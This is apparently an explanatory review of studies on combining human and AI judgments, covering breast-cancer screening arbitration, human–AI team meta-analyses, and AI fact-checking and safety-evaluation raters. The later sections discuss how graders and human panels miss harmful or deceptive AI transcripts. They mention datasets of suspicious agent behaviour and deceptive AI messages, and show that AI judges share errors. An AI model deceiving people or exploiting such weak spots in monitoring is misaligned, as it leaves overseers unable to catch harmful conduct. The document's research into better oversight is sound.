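Some of the AI's correct recalls were probably coincidences. It flagged about 7% of women without cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance. It flagged about 105. If a recall counts only when the AI marks the right place, its sensitivity falls from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for cancers found at the next round. The AI's lead before arbitration therefore came partly from counting recalls regardless of where it marked the image. Some of the human readers' correct recalls may also have been coincidences,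 but the same check isn't possible because the readers did not routinely mark suspicious areas on the digital images.

The clearest losses are the 24 women for whom the AI marked only the cancer. Even in these cases, it is uncertain whether the arbitrators could have seen the cancer, because the specialists who marked the locations usually had the later diagnostic images to guide them. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a study of a Swiss screening programme, reports that radiologists reviewing the earlier mammograms found no abnormality in 68.9% of interval cancers. The cancers that an AI can locate are probably more visible than average, but some may show patterns that people have never learned to recognise.

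The arbitrators could also consult previous mammograms, which the AI did not take into account. These were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless. However, the arbitrators said that the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers that had them, only slightly more than the 60% for arbitrated cases in general. Wrongly placed boxes may have mattered more. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 each, against 0.52 for all women with cancer, and a correct box is less credible beside an obviously wrong one.

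As a group, the dismissals were reasonable. The arbitrators rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. If they had upheld every AI recall, all 93 women with cancer would have been recalled, but so would those 2,307, or about 25 women without cancer for each one with it. Among the women actually recalled in the AI arm, the ratio was four to one.

Yet about 3.9% of the women whom the AI flagged for recall but the arbitrators cleared had cancer, more than twice the 1.6% in the whole study. At that level of risk, neither an immediate recall nor a three-year wait seems quite right. Warren and colleagues suggest that some women could have extra imaging or an earlier follow-up. A different kind of scan would provide evidence that an arbitrator can't get from reviewing the same images.

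They also propose showing arbitrators how confident the AI is in each box and telling them later which women had cancer. Confidence scores alone may not be enough, since the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities and were no more accurate on average. Feedback seems more promising. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before. They had practised on 100 cases with known answers but never learned the outcomes of the cases they arbitrated.

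### A second look at women whom people had cleared

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. The study kept both human readers and added the AI afterwards. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. That result became visible only if the AI recommended recalling a woman the human readers had cleared.

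This happened for 1,345 women. Two or three senior readers then reviewed each case with the AI's marks in front of them. They were told to recall women with clearly suspicious findings or subtle changes that might point to cancer. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%. One in five of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same rate as in routine screening.

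Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, and the human readers had decided against a recall. This shows that people can change their minds when an AI directs them to the right spot. Some apparent shared blind spots may therefore be oversights that a second look can correct. Cancers that no human reader recognises even when they are pointed out are harder to catch.

The reviews were quick, with 63% taking 30 seconds or less. The most common reason for dismissing a case was that previous mammograms showed no notable change (54%), followed by benign features in the marked area (30%). De Vries and colleagues interpret the speed of the reviews as a sign that senior readers could critically assess the AI's opinion and overrule it. But nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women whose cases the readers dismissed will turn out to have cancer, because the three-year follow-up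 is not yet available, and the London arbitrators also looked successful until the researchers counted later cancers.

The additional review behind GEMINI's gain increased the number of human readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The study's main figure, a workload saving of up to 31%, comes from combining this review with a simulated step in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman is clear. Because that step was simulated, the study can't show whether first readers would become more or less careful if they knew no other person would check their all-clears.

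A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), sent the AI's flags to the same consensus conference that discussed the human readers' suspicions. Of the 115 cancers among 15,356 women, 10 were found only because of the AI. The conference had to discuss 2,264 women instead of 1,403, and recalls rose from 689 to 838.

The AI and the human readers missed different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged belonged to a type with a relatively good outlook. The AI missed 13 cancers that people caught, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A simple count of additional cancers is therefore a poor measure of how much harm each reader prevents.

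Arbitrators may also demand stronger evidence from an AI than from a colleague. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. Recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This could be because the panels upheld only the AI's most convincing flags, or because the AI's flags were more accurate to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that the panels held the AI to a higher standard.

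### Deciding how many people should read

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. A radiologist in either group could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

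*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported reading was noninferior. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

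Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so only about 11 fewer cancers surfaced in the two years after screening. Because the groups were randomised, most of the other 65 additional cancers would probably have come to light later, and some might never have caused trouble. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reassurance about this, because it found that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the least aggressive type of pre-invasive cancer. A drop in cancers at the next screening round would be stronger evidence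 that the AI had found them early.

These results can't be attributed to routing alone, because the readers also saw the AI's output. They could see the risk score from the start, and they switched on the AI's marks at the end of their own reading. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The trial tested routing and these other changes together against standard reading. Measuring the effect of routing alone would require a third group, in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them nothing.

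Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. They expected people to search harder when the risk was high and to recall fewer women when it was low. This is the opposite of blinding, and it makes sense when the reader makes the final decision and the advice is usually good. The readers did not simply follow the scores, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group.

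MASAI also avoided the sharp rise in arbitration seen in London. Readers held 2,023 consensus meetings with AI and 1,958 without it. A meeting took place only if a reader had doubts, so an AI flag alone did not trigger one. This left much of the arbitration to individual readers, since a single reader could dismiss the AI's suspicion without anyone else looking at the case.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging the results of MASAI and two other prospective studies because the studies addressed different questions. The same caution applies to comparing the designs in London, Aberdeen and Sweden, which also used different AI systems.

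### Arbitrators for AI evaluations

An AI evaluator who sends disagreements to a panel could lose information as the London centres did. Suppose an automated grader flags 100 transcripts that an expert has passed, and 30 of them really are harmful. The panel members are colleagues with the same training as the expert, and they recognise the harm in only 5 of the 30. They also uphold 5 of the 70 false alarms and dismiss the other 90 flags.

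The panel has settled 70 of the 100 disagreements correctly, exactly as many as if it had rejected every flag unread. But the evaluator sees only that the panel rejected 90 of the grader's 100 flags. The evaluator would naturally conclude that the grader is nearly always wrong when it disagrees with an expert, and may then make it less sensitive. That would remove the remaining useful flags before anyone saw them. Using a second AI model to settle the disagreements can cause the opposite error. If it shares the grader's blind spots, it will tend to reject what the expert has noticed.

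Better arbitration would draw on evidence that neither judge has used. If the grader flags a possible hidden action, for example, an arbitrator with the full system logs can check what the model did, while one who only rereads the transcript may repeat the expert's mistake. The grader should also cite the lines behind each flag, and the arbitrator should judge those lines separately from the whole transcript. Otherwise, a harmful transcript that the grader flagged because of a harmless sentence will count as a success for the grader and an error by the panel, as happened with the 36 women whose marks were in the wrong place.

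Later diagnoses showed which cancers the London arbitrators had missed. Evaluators of AI models rarely get such a clear answer, and a model may be out of use before any harm comes to light. They can get an approximate answer by investigating a random sample of dismissed flags much more thoroughly than the panel did, for instance by rerunning the model in variations of the same situation. In London, the sample would have had to be fairly large, because only about 1 in 26 of the women whose AI recall the arbitrators dismissed had cancer. At that rate, an evaluator would expect to find about four mistakes in 100 dismissed flags.

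## Fact-checking AI answers with AI raters, human raters and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from predicting house prices to spotting fake hotel reviews. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

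Across 370 comparisons, people and AI working together scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below the stronger of the two working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. AI usually helped people, but using the stronger party alone would have given better measured performance on average.

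Combining people with AI improved performance where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and worsened it where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team ran two tasks with the same interface and equally accurate AI. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the two together 69%.

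In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their data can't confirm this, but it would explain why the results depended so much on the person's ability. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference.

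These figures describe AI systems that are now several years old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so the problem may already have been fading. The same team's update for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It again found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that is only a correlation.

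A referee of the 2024 paper raised a more basic objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people often supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare but serious errors, and an average is a poor measure of that risk.

### Verdicts that nobody else has seen

Combining human and AI judgments has worked better when people and AI judge separately and a fixed rule merges their answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written patient cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models each listed their top five diagnoses for the same cases.

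Software translated all the answers into standard medical terms so that two names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate physicians, or the model that produced the list, had been on a separate set of cases. The diagnosis with the most points became the group's first choice.

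Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time. For the model that missed the fewest diagnoses, the published figures imply an opportunity of about 10% of all cases and a risk of about 25%.

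Part of the gain comes from the number of possible answers. There are thousands of possible diseases, so two judges who are both wrong seldom name the same one, and agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when the verdict is only "harmful" or "harmless", because two judges who are both wrong always agree. Asking the grader and the expert to name the specific problem could recover some of the benefit.

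This study simulated its groups from stored answers, did not involve live patients, and used models from 2024 or earlier. But it does show that the average loss in Vaccaro's data is not inevitable.

Independent verdicts can also help with yes-or-no questions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements across ten sets of decisions on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and if they disagreed, a second person broke the tie without seeing the AI's verdict. The researchers simulated this second arrangement from people's unaided answers. It was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

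The tiebreaker's advantage came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to its correct answer only 34% of the time, but an independent tiebreaker agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so using a tiebreaker was more accurate on average. An evaluator who employs people mainly to catch the AI's mistakes might still prefer to show them its advice. Using a tiebreaker also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

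### Checking 1,918 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied an AI evaluation task, checking whether a chatbot's statements are true. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference standard.

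The AI rater was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether the evidence supported each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were.

The team measured the rater's confidence by how consistent its verdicts were across runs. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the rating, and the share of those outputs that gave it became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 verdicts are "accurate", the rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. The lowest possible confidence is 50%, because there are only two possible verdicts.

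The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 usable ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the majority verdict 80.6% and the AI rater 87.7%.

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI and human ratings. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the human majority's verdict for the other 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. The combined accuracy was 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

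### Where the extra accuracy came from

The next table splits the sentences at the 62% threshold. The first row follows from the published figures in the other two.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI rater correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right about 169 times and the human majority about 200 times. Those 30 or so extra correct verdicts account for the whole improvement:

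(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points,

which raises 87.7% to 89.3%. People's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences has no effect on the result. Routing worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were only moderately harder for people. The AI's accuracy fell by 32 points between the first row and the second, and the human majority's by 11.

Routing left more than half of the AI's errors where no person would see them. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold. Running one model 50 times shows whether its answers are consistent, but it can give the same wrong answer every time.

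Routing also discards everything the AI found out about the 280 sentences. In a second round of ratings, a typical person working alone was right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong, and on 71.3% of those it got right (the match with the majority's score in the table is a coincidence). Replacing the AI's verdict with this person's would correct about 68 errors but introduce about 49. Someone who used the AI's work without copying its mistakes might avoid some of those 49.

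### Ten conditions, from no help to a debate

Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, always with a warning that it could be misleading. "Search results" were the AI's queries and the snippets they returned. "Evidence" was the AI's selection of short, verbatim quotations, always shown alongside the search results. "Reasoning" listed the claims and explained how the evidence related to each. In the debate condition, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not.

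The table shows how each kind of help changed individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence (two groups) | Better | No clear change |
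| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The three groups in the "worse" rows relied too much on the AI: when its verdict was wrong, they made more mistakes than people who hadn't seen it. This was most pronounced when the verdict came with evidence and reasoning. Raters who saw all three were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. But their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help, which cancelled out most of the gain.

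Evidence without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, without lowering it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, slightly above the unaided figure). Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only statistically significant overall gain among the nine kinds of help. The groups that saw reasoning, a verdict or the AI's confidence also had slightly higher overall accuracy than the unaided group, but differences that small could be due to chance.

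One plausible explanation is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In Meehl's terms, the AI collected the information and the person combined it. This reverses the usual advice from research on clinical prediction, but on these sentences the AI had combined the information inconsistently from run to run.

An AI verdict is worth showing only if the AI is right often enough. If this experiment's effects held elsewhere, evidence with reasoning and a verdict would beat evidence alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the routed sentences. It was right well over 74% of the time on the sentences it was confident about, but it did better on those with no person involved. The form of help that works best across all cases can therefore be a poor choice for the difficult ones that routing selects.

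The overall benefit of evidence could be due to chance. If evidence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). But with nine kinds of help to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong roughly one time in five. Every kind of help also made raters slower.

Paying raters more for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters with this incentive did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4% without it), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed it when it was wrong. With the bonus, showing raters evidence no longer had a significant advantage over giving them no help.

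The debate group had the lowest accuracy, at 64.9%, although the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance. This was a weak test of debate because the team hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, so many may have ignored it.

To get enough ratings for majority verdicts, the team reran the evidence condition with 264 people. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% with the unaided verdicts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the new round was open to people from all the previous ones, and many raters had more experience than those who gave the unaided verdicts. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the increase.

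### What changed with practice

A later round supports that suspicion. The team recruited from the same pool, and by then many people had gained experience with this task or similar fact-checking work. Individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones.

| Help for the human raters | Combined accuracy in the later round |
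|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of help now lowered overall individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, since every combination in the table beat the AI's 87.7%. Without any help, the experienced raters also nearly reached the 91.3% that the team had earlier achieved with evidence.

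The likely reason is that the raters had improved while the AI had not. An AI that is right 60.5% of the time is less useful to a rater who scores 74% than to one who scores 67%, and its wrong verdicts are just as persuasive. But practice was not randomly assigned, so the average may have risen only because less accurate raters left the pool.

Most research on people and AI can't detect changes of this kind. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's 2024 average. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback about which answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but received no feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people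 received both explanations and feedback, combinations tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), but this estimate rests on only 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero.

None of those experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. The pattern does suggest that practice at checking facts is different from practice at judging when the AI is wrong. Jain's raters became better at checking facts, but as the team describes the task, they were not shown the correct answer after each sentence, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was likely to be wrong. Seeing the correct answers might have made the AI's reasoning and verdicts useful to them, though this is untested.

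### How far the result is likely to carry

Jain's human raters were crowd workers, and expert reviewers may need different help or none. The results on practice suggest that more skilled people gain less from the AI's output and can lose more from its verdicts. But routing cases to more skilled people is also more valuable, because the gain depends on how much better they are than the AI on the cases they receive.

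Routing also requires a confidence score that identifies the AI's weak cases. The confidence score of Jain's rater did this fairly well, since accuracy rose steadily with confidence. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the result, so 89.3% is slightly optimistic. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on the exact threshold. On other safety-related tasks, however, Shi and colleagues found that even the best routing rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single judge.

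AI help with difficult cases also works unevenly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a follow-up on items where the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

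A second method in the follow-up split each question into smaller ones and gave people only the ones the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 10 points on a fact-checking test and by 25 points on a reading test. It did not rise on three tests of detecting deception, probably because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Unlike facts, which can often be checked one claim at a time, deception may be visible only in how the parts of a conversation fit together.

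An AI evaluator can find out in advance whether routing is likely to help by comparing the grader with the experts only on low-confidence transcripts with known answers, separate from those used to set the threshold. The sample can't be very small. In Jain's data, a typical rater and the AI disagreed on about 42% of the uncertain sentences. With that much disagreement, chance could easily produce an 11-point advantage for the experts in a sample of 50, where it would amount to only five or six transcripts. In a sample of 280, the same advantage would be about 30 transcripts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

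## Human and AI raters on eight safety-related test sets

Jain's fact-checking study covered one task and one AI rater. In a later study, Shi and colleagues, a team led by Jain, tested whether people and AI also complement each other on a wider range of safety-related judgments. They compared people with two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The datasets cover six domains: factual knowledge, reasoning, values, bias, unsafe actions by AI agents, and deception.

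The 416 human raters came from Prolific. Three people answered each item without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items. Each group of three formed a committee, whose verdict was the most common answer among its members. Each model answered every item five times, and its most common response was used as its final answer.

The team reviewed more than forty existing tests. To qualify, a test had to resemble real oversight work, have reference answers that were at least 90% accurate, and be hard enough that an AI model scored below 70% in a trial run. The team most often rejected tests because AI already did too well on them. On a test of finding backdoors in code, for example, the model scored 95.8%.

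### Different mistakes

Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The next table shows how their results overlap. The figures for items both got right and items both got wrong follow from the other published numbers.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Choosing perfectly between the human and Sonnet ratings would give 78.0% accuracy, 12.7 percentage points more than using Sonnet alone. The results for Gemini were similar, with people right and Gemini wrong on 13.2% of items and the reverse on 14.2%.

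The committee's and Sonnet's mistakes were far from independent, because some items are hard for everyone. Both were wrong on 22.0% of items. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 87.0% accuracy.

Choosing tests that AI finds difficult also makes the possible gain look larger than it would be in ordinary work. People can't correct more answers than the AI gets wrong, so on the rejected code test they could have added at most 4.2 points. The gain also depends on the raters' skill. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was right on 68.9% of items, not much more often than Sonnet here, but the human majority was right on only 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items.

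### What a second AI grader would add

Shi and colleagues' data suggest that replacing expert review with a second AI grader to save time would lose a good part of the benefit of combining human and AI judgment. The correlation in correctness was 0.41 between people and AI models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

Sonnet alone was right on 67.0% of the 3,163 held-out test items. If the better answer were always chosen, pairing Sonnet with Gemini would raise accuracy to 74.9%, and pairing it with a human committee would raise it to 79.1%. Replacing the people with Gemini would cut the largest possible gain from 12.1 percentage points to 7.9, even though Gemini and the committees were about equally accurate. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

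Adding more AI graders doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. They tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a general test of choosing the better of two answers, r was 0.56, so the three models were worth 3 ÷ 2.12 = 1.4 independent judges. On a safety test, r was 0.60, and the majority vote was right on 68.0% of items, less often than the 71% that the models averaged individually.

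Larger panels had the same weakness in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges on three tests of reasoning about short texts. The corresponding figures for human annotators were higher, from 4.0 to 5.8. When all nine models agreed on an item in one of these tests, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

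Choosing a grader from another company may not help much either, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike. If that pattern continues, a second AI grader will add less as graders improve.

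Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of these correlations. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge who gives the correct answer is marked wrong, so accurate judges appear to fail together. The three leading models were marked correct on 91% to 93% of the general test, so even a few wrong reference answers could account for a large share of their apparent errors.

A low correlation between raters' errors is not enough to make combining their judgments useful, because random guesses are uncorrelated with everything. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four AI models to identify AI-generated photographs of the kind used as evidence in legal disputes. The models made very similar errors, and people's errors were largely unrelated to theirs. But on images from the two best generators, people were right only 48.5% and 51.0%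 of the time, no better than chance, so their independent judgments added no useful information on those images.

### Where people corrected the AI

The next table compares the eight datasets on the items set aside for testing. The percentages follow from the published accuracies of the committees, Sonnet and a perfect chooser.

| Dataset | What the judge decides | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
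|---|---|---|---|
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 17.0% | 24.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 16.0% | about 24% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| BBEH-Safety | Answers to reasoning puzzles | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| FACTS | Answers to factual questions | 10.0% | 10.8% |
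| SafeAgentBench | Whether a robot should refuse a task | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Difference Awareness | When groups should be treated differently | 6.9% | 53.5% |

Human raters had a lot to add on the two deception datasets, SHADE-Arena and Liar's Bench. They had more to add only on Attune, a dataset about values, but its reference answers are less certain. Those answers record the original user's preference, and neither the raters nor the models saw the earlier conversation that might have explained it.

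The figures for deception also need care. On Liar's Bench, the committees were right on 46.9% of items and Sonnet on 46.6%, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions. If it were possible to choose the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the committee had it, accuracy would reach 61.5%. Choosing the same way between Sonnet and a coin would give about 73%, because the coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. No real procedure could achieve this, since nothing distinguishes the lucky tosses from the others, and human corrections are likewise useful only if they come from something people noticed.

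On one group of Liar's Bench items, people helped remove Sonnet's false alarms but did not help find more deception. They correctly cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had flagged, while Sonnet correctly cleared only two that people had flagged, a difference too large to be luck. Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people had missed, and people caught none that Sonnet had missed.

The pattern reversed on SafeAgentBench. When tasks specified the objects and actions in detail, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. An evaluator therefore needs to know which kind of error the experts correct.

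A change to the prompt might remove some of the human advantage. When Sonnet marked several statements in a CulturalBench question as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. Of the 1,227 questions, 1,141 have exactly one true statement. Telling the model this might prevent many of the errors, although the team didn't test it.

### A loss that the average hides

Shi and colleagues adapted two kinds of AI help from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. In the first, Sonnet suggested three likely answers instead of two, in random order and without showing its confidence, so that raters would not just pick its top answer. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. The rater could change these answers and answered the remaining questions, and Gemini then combined all the answers into a final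 one for the rater to review.

Neither kind of help changed the committees' overall accuracy much. They were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggested answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions.

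This loss does not show in the average because people also became more accurate on items the AI got right. The table converts the published rates into correct answers per 1,000 items.

| Help for the committee | Correct where the AI was wrong | Correct where the AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 71 | 546 | 617 |
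| None, compared with Gemini | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 80 | 565 | 645 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, the committees lost 56 correct answers and gained 48. An evaluator who already has Sonnet's verdicts loses more than the net change of eight, because Sonnet had answered the 56 incorrectly and already had the 48 right. A perfect chooser's accuracy would fall from 78.0% to 72.4%. With Gemini's help, the committees' accuracy rose by two points, but a perfect chooser's would fall from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

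When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another on its list was right, people rarely chose that one. Among raters who chose from the list, 11% picked it on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on CulturalBench it had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions. It left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed the AI's work.

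Weak assistants caused some of the drop in accuracy. The models could search the web when they answered FACTS and CulturalBench questions for the comparison, but not when they helped people. On FACTS, Sonnet's suggestions lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points. But help also made people worse at judging detailed unsafe plans for robots, where web searches should matter much less. They correctly refused 89.7% of these plans without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

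The groups being compared may have differed in skill, because the team collected the data for each condition in separate Prolific studies and its records don't show that people were assigned at random. But less skilled raters should do worse whether the AI was right or wrong, and these raters did worse where it was wrong and better where it was right. Copying the AI explains this pattern more easily than a difference in skill does.

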